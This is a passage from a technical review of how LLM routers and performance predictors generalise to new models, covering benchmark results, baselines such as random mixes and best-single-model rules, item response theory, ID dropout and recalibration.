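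The combined router scored 0.623 and UniRouter alone scored 0.590 on the area under the curve of quality against cost when all eleven models were available. Both routers had the same new models to choose from, so the difference measures the benefit of choosing answer lengths. Measuring how much either router lost because the models were new would require a third router trained on all eleven.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, did include such a comparison. Their router calls a model, reads its answer, and then either stops or calls another, up to three in total. It represents each model by a short text description. They trained the router on one pool of models, then replaced the three it had chosen most often (GPT-5, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B.

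| | Average score | Questions sent to the replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 59.3% | 0% |
| New pool, no retraining | 54.0% | 98.2% |
| New pool, retrained | 60.6% | 97.6% |

The router therefore kept 89% of the score that retraining achieved. The loss looks larger in the unweighted averages of the nine benchmark scores, which are 68.1%, 58.9% and 68.5%. The published averages may give more weight to benchmarks with more questions.

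Huang and colleagues take the 98.2% as a sign that the router can use new models. But a router could reach that figure by preferring any model whose description sounds capable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's description calls it a high-capability model for complex problems. A better test is whether the router chose well among the three new models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 66.0% without retraining and 86.8% with it. In the study's main experiment, which seems to have used different test questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 85.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 75.0% and Qwen3-235B 55.0%. Without retraining, the router probably sent many GPQA questions to the two weaker models, and always choosing Gemini might well have scored higher.

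It is also unclear how much information the router had about the replacements. Its inputs include each model's description and its past results on different types of question. The paper doesn't report whether the replacements had such results. If they did, the router had far more information about them than a paragraph of text.

In *Breaking Model Lock-in*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented ZeroRouter, which uses item response theory with 20 abilities per model instead of one. They estimated the properties of questions from the results of 200 leaderboard models and trained a small language model to predict those properties from a question's text. The router estimates a new model's 20 abilities from its answers to 200 reference questions, without retraining.

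They collected 50 models released after the training data ended. In one simulation, the router chose among six models, and each new release replaced the weakest. The router's performance gradually rose when it prioritized accuracy, but the same would happen to a router that always chose the best of the six, because the models were improving.

A more informative experiment compared methods when each had only 200 questions to learn about a new model from. The score combined accuracy, cost and speed. With weights that favoured accuracy, ZeroRouter scored 0.39 and the best rival 0.38, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Its advantage was clearer when the weights favoured cost or speed. ZeroRouter scored 0.39 with reference questions picked to cover as many of the 20 abilities as possible, but only 0.27 with random ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues had found no consistent benefit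 from careful selection, though their assessor learned from the pattern of answers and did not estimate abilities.

These tests satisfy different hold-out rules:

| Test | New models | Information about each new model | Hold-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 5 added to 6 | Graded answers to validation questions | Random models at best, since four have relatives |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 replacements | Description, perhaps past results | Random models at best, since Qwen3-235B has a sibling in training |
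| Yan and colleagues | 50 later releases | 200 graded answers | Release date |
| *ModelLens*, later models | 375 | Name, description, size, family | Release date |
| *ModelLens*, missing families | 4,943 | Name, description, size | Whole families |

None of the three router studies held out whole model families, so they can't show whether a router would work on models from an unseen family.

### What routers gain on models they know

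Routers gain little from the question itself, even when choosing among models seen in training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same training and test questions for each. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of them was the nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them.

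All the methods were far less accurate than an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. On a benchmark with nine models, the best method was 68.4% accurate and the oracle 82.7%. Across the five benchmarks, the gap ranged from 10.6 to 29.4 points. Part of the gap could be luck, because one of the nine models may happen to answer a question correctly that it would usually get wrong. To check this, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per model and used the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only to 81.7%, so luck explained little of the gap.

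Questions that few models could answer made up 14% of the nine-model benchmark but accounted for about 65% of the loss. The routers sent these questions to nearly the same models as other questions, mainly the model with the best overall record, although correct answers to them were spread much more evenly across models. Different routers sometimes chose different models on as many as 70% of questions, but each router won about as many of those questions as it lost.

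Lu and colleagues also measured concordance. For each question, they paired every model that was right with every model that was wrong, and counted how often the router gave the right one a higher prediction. Concordance ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 depending on the router and benchmark. A high value can again come from base rates alone. In the invented table from the first section, ranking the four models by their overall record orders 15 of the 17 such pairs correctly, for a concordance of 0.88, with both mistakes on the Welsh proverb.

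More training data helped only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger text encoder, and fine-tuned it for routing. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average but were still 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method matched their average accuracy of 69.4% with the same additional data and a larger encoder, but no fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt to do much better, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that their predictors became more accurate when they could read the answer.

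### Routers against a weighted coin

When cost matters, the right baseline for a router is a random mix of two models. Suppose a cheap model gets 70% right for $1 and a strong one gets 80% right for $11. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss for each question gives 75% for $6 on average, so a router that costs $6 has to exceed 75% to be worth using. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, applied this test to six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions on subjects such as coding, maths and office work. Their baseline mixed Gemini 3.7 Flash with Opus 5.

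Every router was less accurate than the random mix at the same cost, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. The difference was significant for every router except vLLM's, which Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training data. The Gemini model was 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so every mix of the two was within 1.6 points of Gemini alone. By the point estimates, 12 of the 14 settings were therefore less accurate than sending every question to Gemini.

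Some routers had worse models to choose from, so this doesn't prove that the routers' predictions were useless. But the routers still failed to beat the random mix when Wang and colleagues restricted it to models that each router could use. The team, which works at Fastino Labs, also built its own router for the Gemini and Opus pair, but it was no more accurate than the random mix, since the cheap model was so good that any router had little to gain.

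Wang and colleagues then asked whether models have distinct strengths that a router could exploit. They fitted the results of 26 models using one ability per model and one difficulty per question, then included as many as eight further dimensions for specialised skills. The extra dimensions reduced the average logarithmic loss only from 0.27 to 0.24, even though the fit used the test results to estimate the models' skills. If one ability explains most of the results, the strongest model is nearly always the best choice for accuracy, and a router can mainly save money. Wang and colleagues note that specialisation mattered more in some older collections of models.

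The same formula shows why a router may seem to ignore difficulty. If a strong model has ability 2 and a cheap one has ability 0, the strong model's advantage is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-\delta)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta}}$$

This is 0.46 on a question of difficulty 1, but only 0.04 on one of difficulty 5, which both models will probably fail. A router that weighs accuracy against cost should therefore reserve the strong model for questions of medium difficulty. The commercial routers' choices were at most weakly related to difficulty. That alone doesn't indicate poor prediction, but their failure to beat the random mix is stronger evidence of it.

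### Shortcuts in the question

A router can also rely on shortcuts in the question, such as its topic, format or keywords. In 13 of the 14 commercial settings, the benchmark a question came from was a good predictor of which model the router chose. If the maths questions in its training data were mostly hard, a router may learn to send all maths to an expensive model, including simple sums. Similarly, a router that treats the word "theorem" as a sign of difficulty could send an easy question containing that word to an expensive model and a hard question in everyday language to a weak one. Builders can test for this by rewording questions without changing their meaning and checking whether the router's choices change.

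Such shortcuts stop working when the questions change. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested routers on familiar models but held out one source of questions at a time. They measured utility (accuracy minus a penalty for cost), averaged over 13 penalties.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each penalty | 0.662 | 0.758 |
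| Nearest neighbours, text embeddings | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Ridge regression, text embeddings | 0.680 | 0.767 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |

With ordinary text embeddings, the nearest-neighbour router did no better than always using the best single model. When a question's own source was in the training data, over 95% of its 100 nearest neighbours came from that source. Without that source, most of the neighbours came from one other source with a similar topic or format, which was often little help in choosing the right model.

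Some routers beat the best single model on these averages. The averages include penalties for cost, so a router can have higher utility than the best model without being more accurate. Replacing the text embeddings with a language model's internal activity as it reads the question helped most methods, including nearest neighbours. The neighbours then more often had the same answer format as the new question, which may explain part of the gain.

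### Always choosing the strongest model

A router can seem to generalise to a new model even if it can't predict which questions each model will get right. Suppose a router has only Models B, C and D from the small invented table. It always chooses B, which has the best record, and gets four of the six questions right. Model A is then added, its reference answers show that it is stronger, and the router sends every question to A and gets five right. The router has improved without retraining by using a model it had never seen, but it still can't predict which questions A will fail. An oracle would get five right without A and six with it, so the router is one question short in both cases.

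Real routers can behave almost exactly like this. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, an existing router called HybridLLM was supposed to choose between a cheap model and GPT-5 based on each question's difficulty. It matched GPT-5's score on all ten benchmarks at almost the same cost, so it must have sent nearly every question to GPT-5. It still beat a random choice among the 13 available models by 13 points.

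Better models can also account for gains that look like better routing. *ModelLens* used its rankings to choose a new set of six models for a router called Router-R1. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the router's score rose from 0.388 to 0.524. Simply replacing each old model with the latest release of similar size from the same family, where there was one, raised the score to 0.508, which is almost nine tenths of the same gain.

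Builders should therefore compare a router with a rule that sends every question to the model with the best score on the reference questions. If the router receives 200 graded answers from each new model, the rule should receive the same 200. That many answers can identify a clearly stronger model but not a slightly stronger one, since a score of 70% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about six points. Builders should also report how often the router and the rule choose different models, and how often each choice is right when they do. Where cost matters, they should replace the rule with a random mix of models that costs the same as the router. If a router beats these baselines on a held-out model family, it can use something besides the new models' overall strength.

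## Training methods that reduce reliance on model identity

An assessor memorises particular models when that is the easiest way to reduce its training loss. Entity-balanced training stops it from memorising only their base rates. The methods below make the assessor rely on information that is also available for new models.

### Hiding the model's ID

*ModelLens* gives its ranker some practice without IDs. Its method, ID dropout, draws on DropoutNet, a 2017 technique for recommending items that nobody has rated yet. Each training model has an ID embedding $e_m$. During training, the ranker sometimes replaces it with a shared "unknown" vector:

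$$\tilde e_m = \begin{cases} e_{\text{unknown}} & \text{with probability } p \\ e_m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The builders set $p$ to 0.1. Training also adjusts the unknown vector, so the vector comes to represent a typical model, and the network learns to predict from the model's name, description, size and family. For a new model, the network uses the unknown vector and needs only those facts about the model.

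Even when the ID is missing, the name and description can still identify a training model. The ranker turns the name into 512 learned numbers and the description into another 1,536. All of a model's results come with the same name, so the network can learn the model's base rate from it. When the builders measured each input's contribution, the name and the description each helped considerably alone but added less together, which they attribute to overlapping information about the model's identity.

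Hiding a model's name and description along with its ID would make training more realistic, but the ranker would then need other information, such as reference answers, to tell models apart. Hiding the family label in some examples would also train a shared vector for unknown families, which the ranker lacked in its family test.

Some routers don't use model IDs. According to a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, the router EmbedLLM learns a vector for each model from its results and needs retraining for every new one, while GraphRouter can add models without retraining because it uses their characteristics. *Router-R1* (2025) uses a language model that reads a text description of each candidate. Adding two unseen models left its scores on four benchmarks the same or slightly higher. A router that ignored both new models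 would also have kept its scores, so only the slight rise suggests that the descriptions helped. Descriptions can also mislead, as they probably did when the router by Huang and colleagues chose among its three replacement models.

### Describing a model by its ability

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes a model by its estimated ability. The two-parameter version predicts success as

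$$p(m,q) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_q(\theta_m-\delta_q)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\delta_q$ is the question's difficulty, and $\alpha_q$ is its discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. With every $\alpha_q$ equal to 1, this becomes the Rasch model, which has the same form as the difficulty baseline described earlier.

Builders estimate the difficulties and discriminations from the training models' results. They then keep these numbers fixed and look for the ability that best explains a new model's answers. Suppose a new model answers four questions:

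| Difficulty | Discrimination | Answer | Predicted success if ability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Right | 0.82 |
| 0 | 2 | Right | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | Wrong | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | Wrong | 0.18 |

The best-fitting ability is the one that satisfies

$$\sum_q \alpha_q\,(z_q - p_q) = 0$$

where $z_q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At an ability of 0.5, the sum is 0.18 + 2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.27 − 0.18 = 0.

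Four answers are weak evidence of a new model's ability, so Krumdick and colleagues combine them with the spread of abilities among the training models. If those abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ability estimate in the example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.6. On another question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the model's predicted chance of success is 0.34. Abilities within one standard error of the estimate would give chances from 0.22 to 0.48.

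Because of this shrinkage, a model that answered all four questions correctly would get an estimated ability of only 1.4, however strong it was. Builders would need harder questions to measure much stronger models.

In return, the method can memorise little about individual models. With the question parameters fixed, a model's ability estimate depends only on the total discrimination of the questions it got right, which is 3 in the example. This reduces 100 reference answers, which could identify almost any model, to a single number. But two models with the same ability estimate get the same prediction on every question, even if one is good at law and the other at maths.

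Extra abilities can capture some of these differences. Krumdick and colleagues add three to a general ability, and train the formula to predict well both from all four and from the general ability alone. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) instead groups validation questions into clusters and describes a new model by its results in each cluster. Both approaches need more answers than a single ability does, because each extra number has its own uncertainty.

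### How well ability estimates carry over

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to the results of 183 language models on 78,712 questions from 22 datasets. In the main test, they hid 20% of the results at random, so nearly every hidden result involved a model and a question that also appeared in the training data. The AUROC was 0.83 with one ability estimate per model and 0.87 with a separate estimate for each dataset. Adding a discrimination parameter, with or without a guessing parameter, didn't improve the results. Much of the accuracy came from question difficulty.

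In another test, they estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. The Rasch predictions had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.50 when the model's average score was used as the prediction for every question. The ability estimate is also the same for every question, so the 0.78 comes entirely from the estimates of question difficulty.

Truong and colleagues predict a new question's difficulty from its text, because there are no results to estimate it from. The prediction is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the text's Llama 3.1 8B embedding, and they learn the weights from the models' results on all the questions together. These predicted difficulties fitted the results about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question. The approach may work less well on new kinds of question, where assessors based on text embeddings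 have often done badly.

They also tried predicting a new model's ability without any answers, from the computation $C_m$ that went into training it:

$$\theta_m = \kappa_0 + \kappa_1 \log C_m$$

They had this figure for 77 models, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The AUROC was 0.84 on the training models and questions, and 0.82 on new models and new questions. A line with two fitted parameters can hardly memorise individual models, so having related models in the training set probably helped little. However, the known question difficulties could account for much of the 0.82.

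The amount of computation also doesn't reflect changes that developers make after pretraining. In the same study, four versions of GPT-3.5 had abilities ranging from −0.63 to 0.99 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. On a question with a difficulty of 0, the lowest ability gives a 35% chance of success and the highest gives 73%. The versions presumably needed similar amounts of computation, so the formula would give them nearly the same ability.

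Krumdick and colleagues tested ability estimates on WILD, their dataset of 65 models and 109,564 questions. Their method chose each question for a new model based on the model's earlier answers, favouring questions that would reduce the uncertainty of the predictions. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's average scores on 112 other tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6. When the method also took the length of questions and answers into account, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach an error of 7 points.

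These figures are for new models on known questions, because the training models had already answered the questions in all 112 tasks. The 65 models came from 26 organisations and the test models were drawn at random, so many test models probably had related models in the training set.

### Rehearsing the test

Builders could also practise for held-out models during training. In each round, they would hide a few model families, train on the others and check the predictions for the hidden ones. Hiding a family for one round isn't enough, because the assessor has already learned from it in earlier rounds. Some methods for domain generalisation, which prepares predictors for unfamiliar kinds of data, deal with this by adding a trial step:

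$$\min_\varphi\; L_{\text{visible}}(\varphi) + \beta\, L_{\text{hidden}}\big(\varphi - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{visible}}(\varphi)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for the assessor's parameters, and the large brackets contain the values they would have after a small step that improves predictions for the visible models. The second term measures how well the assessor would then predict the hidden models, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that term. Memorising that one visible model fails at law wouldn't help predict the hidden models, so training favours steps that improve predictions for both groups. The method needs enough families to hide some in each round, so it would be of little use with the eight OpenAI models that Pacchiardi and colleagues used for training on KindsOfReasoning.

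No published assessor appears to use this method. The closest example may be RouteFM, a router that Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, trained on 1.73 million results. Each training round draws 6 to 24 models without names and gives the router between 8 and 1,024 graded questions for each. The router then predicts how well each model will do on 16 to 32 other questions. RouteFM therefore treats every model as unknown in every round instead of hiding only some. The same models can return in later rounds, so the router could still learn to recognise one from its results, but this is harder than with fixed reference questions because the graded questions vary.

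Lai and Ye kept MMR-Bench, a benchmark whose questions can include images, out of training, then tested the router on it without retraining. The table shows the average quality of the chosen models' answers.

| Graded questions per model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 40% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteFM | 0.732 | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.710 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.761 |
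| Context-Mean | 0.707 | 0.731 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.758 |

Context-Mean appears to always choose the model with the best average on the graded questions. Apart from RouteFM, no method beat it with 32 or 64 graded questions, and two published routers matched its score to four decimal places at every sample size. RouteFM's lead over Context-Mean fell from 2.6 points with 8 graded questions to 0.5 with 32. Its lead with few graded questions may come from better identifying the strongest model overall. For example, its inputs include each model's relative cost, and expensive models are usually stronger.

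Lai and Ye also added a new model to an existing pool of models. With the new model's graded answers to 8 questions, RouteFM did better than competing routers that they had refitted. With 16, it did better than it had without the new model. They held out a benchmark but no model families, so the test can't show whether RouteFM works for an unfamiliar family.

### More models, and more varied ones

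A larger set of training models gives better estimates of question difficulty. If half of all models can answer a question, the share of $k$ unrelated training models that can answer it has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{k}$. That is 0.18 for 8 models, 0.09 for 30 and 0.07 for 50.

Related models add less. When models come in families of $n$ and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of unrelated models is

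$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty models in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family, provide about as much information as nine unrelated models. Krumdick and colleagues made a similar point about the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most of the thousands of models are adapted from a few base models.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how the error in predicting average benchmark scores changes with the number of training models. They tested only three set sizes, 15, 30 and 50, and drew the models from across the whole range of scores. Their method, which combines selected questions with regression, had higher errors than item response theory with 15 models, but lower errors than all the other methods with 30 and 50. There seems to be no similar measurement for an assessor that predicts single answers.

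A large training set doesn't necessarily have useful variety. In its family test, *ModelLens* had about 1.2 million results from other families, but these didn't help it rank models from the families left out of training. To separate the effect of variety from that of size, builders could train an assessor on 2, 4, 8 and 16 families with the same total number of results, and test every version on the same held-out families.

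### Adapting after release

Once a new model is available, users can grade some of its answers and use the grades to correct the assessor's predictions. Recalibration fits a curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed success rates. Xiao and colleagues used about 700 graded answers to recalibrate their pooled predictor for TriviaQA. This also raised its accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, but the AUROC didn't change because the correction barely altered the order of the predictions.

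The study's predictions for its two held-out models needed little correction, but predictions for a much stronger model might need more. With only 100 graded answers, a flexible correction curve could fit noise, so shifting all the predicted log-odds by the same constant is safer.

Neither correction can repair a wrong pattern of strengths. Take the invented Model C, which gets 90% of law questions and 30% of maths questions right, while the assessor predicts the reverse. A short fit can correct each subject separately by treating the original prediction as if it were worth ten graded answers:

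| Graded answers per subject | Law prediction | Maths prediction | AUROC on Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10 (9 law and 3 maths right) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 (18 law and 6 maths right) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Ten answers per subject cancel the mistaken pattern, and twenty reverse it. Giving the original prediction less weight would correct the error faster but let chance results distort good predictions. Builders can use validation models to choose the weight. More subjects require more answers, and the correction misses any weakness that spans several subjects.

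Fine-tuning a router on new data doesn't always improve it. Lai and Ye fine-tuned RouteFM on labelled results from 20% of MMR-Bench, and its score changed by between −0.13 and +0.05 points. Training the same network from scratch on those results gave scores up to 1.1 points below the original router's. These results are for a new benchmark, so fine-tuning might help more with a new model whose strengths are unusual.

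### Costs on known models

| Method | What a new model must supply | Cost on known models | Test on held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID dropout | Name, description, size and family | Not measured separately | 13 families, but no version without dropout |
| One ability per model | A few graded answers, or its training computation | 0.04 AUROC compared with one ability per dataset | For average benchmark scores |
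| Trial step with hidden families | Whatever model features the assessor uses | Unknown for assessors | None |
| RouteFM's anonymous training | At least 8 graded answers | Not measured against a router that stores full histories | None |
| More varied models | Nothing extra | No loss when Xiao and colleagues pooled eight models | None that varied the number of families |
| Recalibration or short fit | Graded answers | None if known models keep their old predictions | For average benchmark scores |

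ID dropout probably lowers performance on known models only slightly, since the ranker still receives their IDs when it is in use. At filling gaps in a partly known table, *ModelLens* scored 0.868, while matrix factorisation, which relies on learned IDs, scored 0.843. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. On a known model, removing names completely lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' predictor somewhat but barely lowered its AUROC.

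Bowyer and colleagues tested item response theory, which estimates a model's ability, and AIPW, which fits a regression to the new model's own answers, on new model families. The error of item response theory rose slightly and that of AIPW hardly changed, but item response theory still had the smaller error.

A company can avoid most of these drawbacks by running two assessors. One uses all available data on the models already in service. The other doesn't use model IDs, and it assesses each new model until the company has enough of that model's graded answers to train an assessor specific to it.
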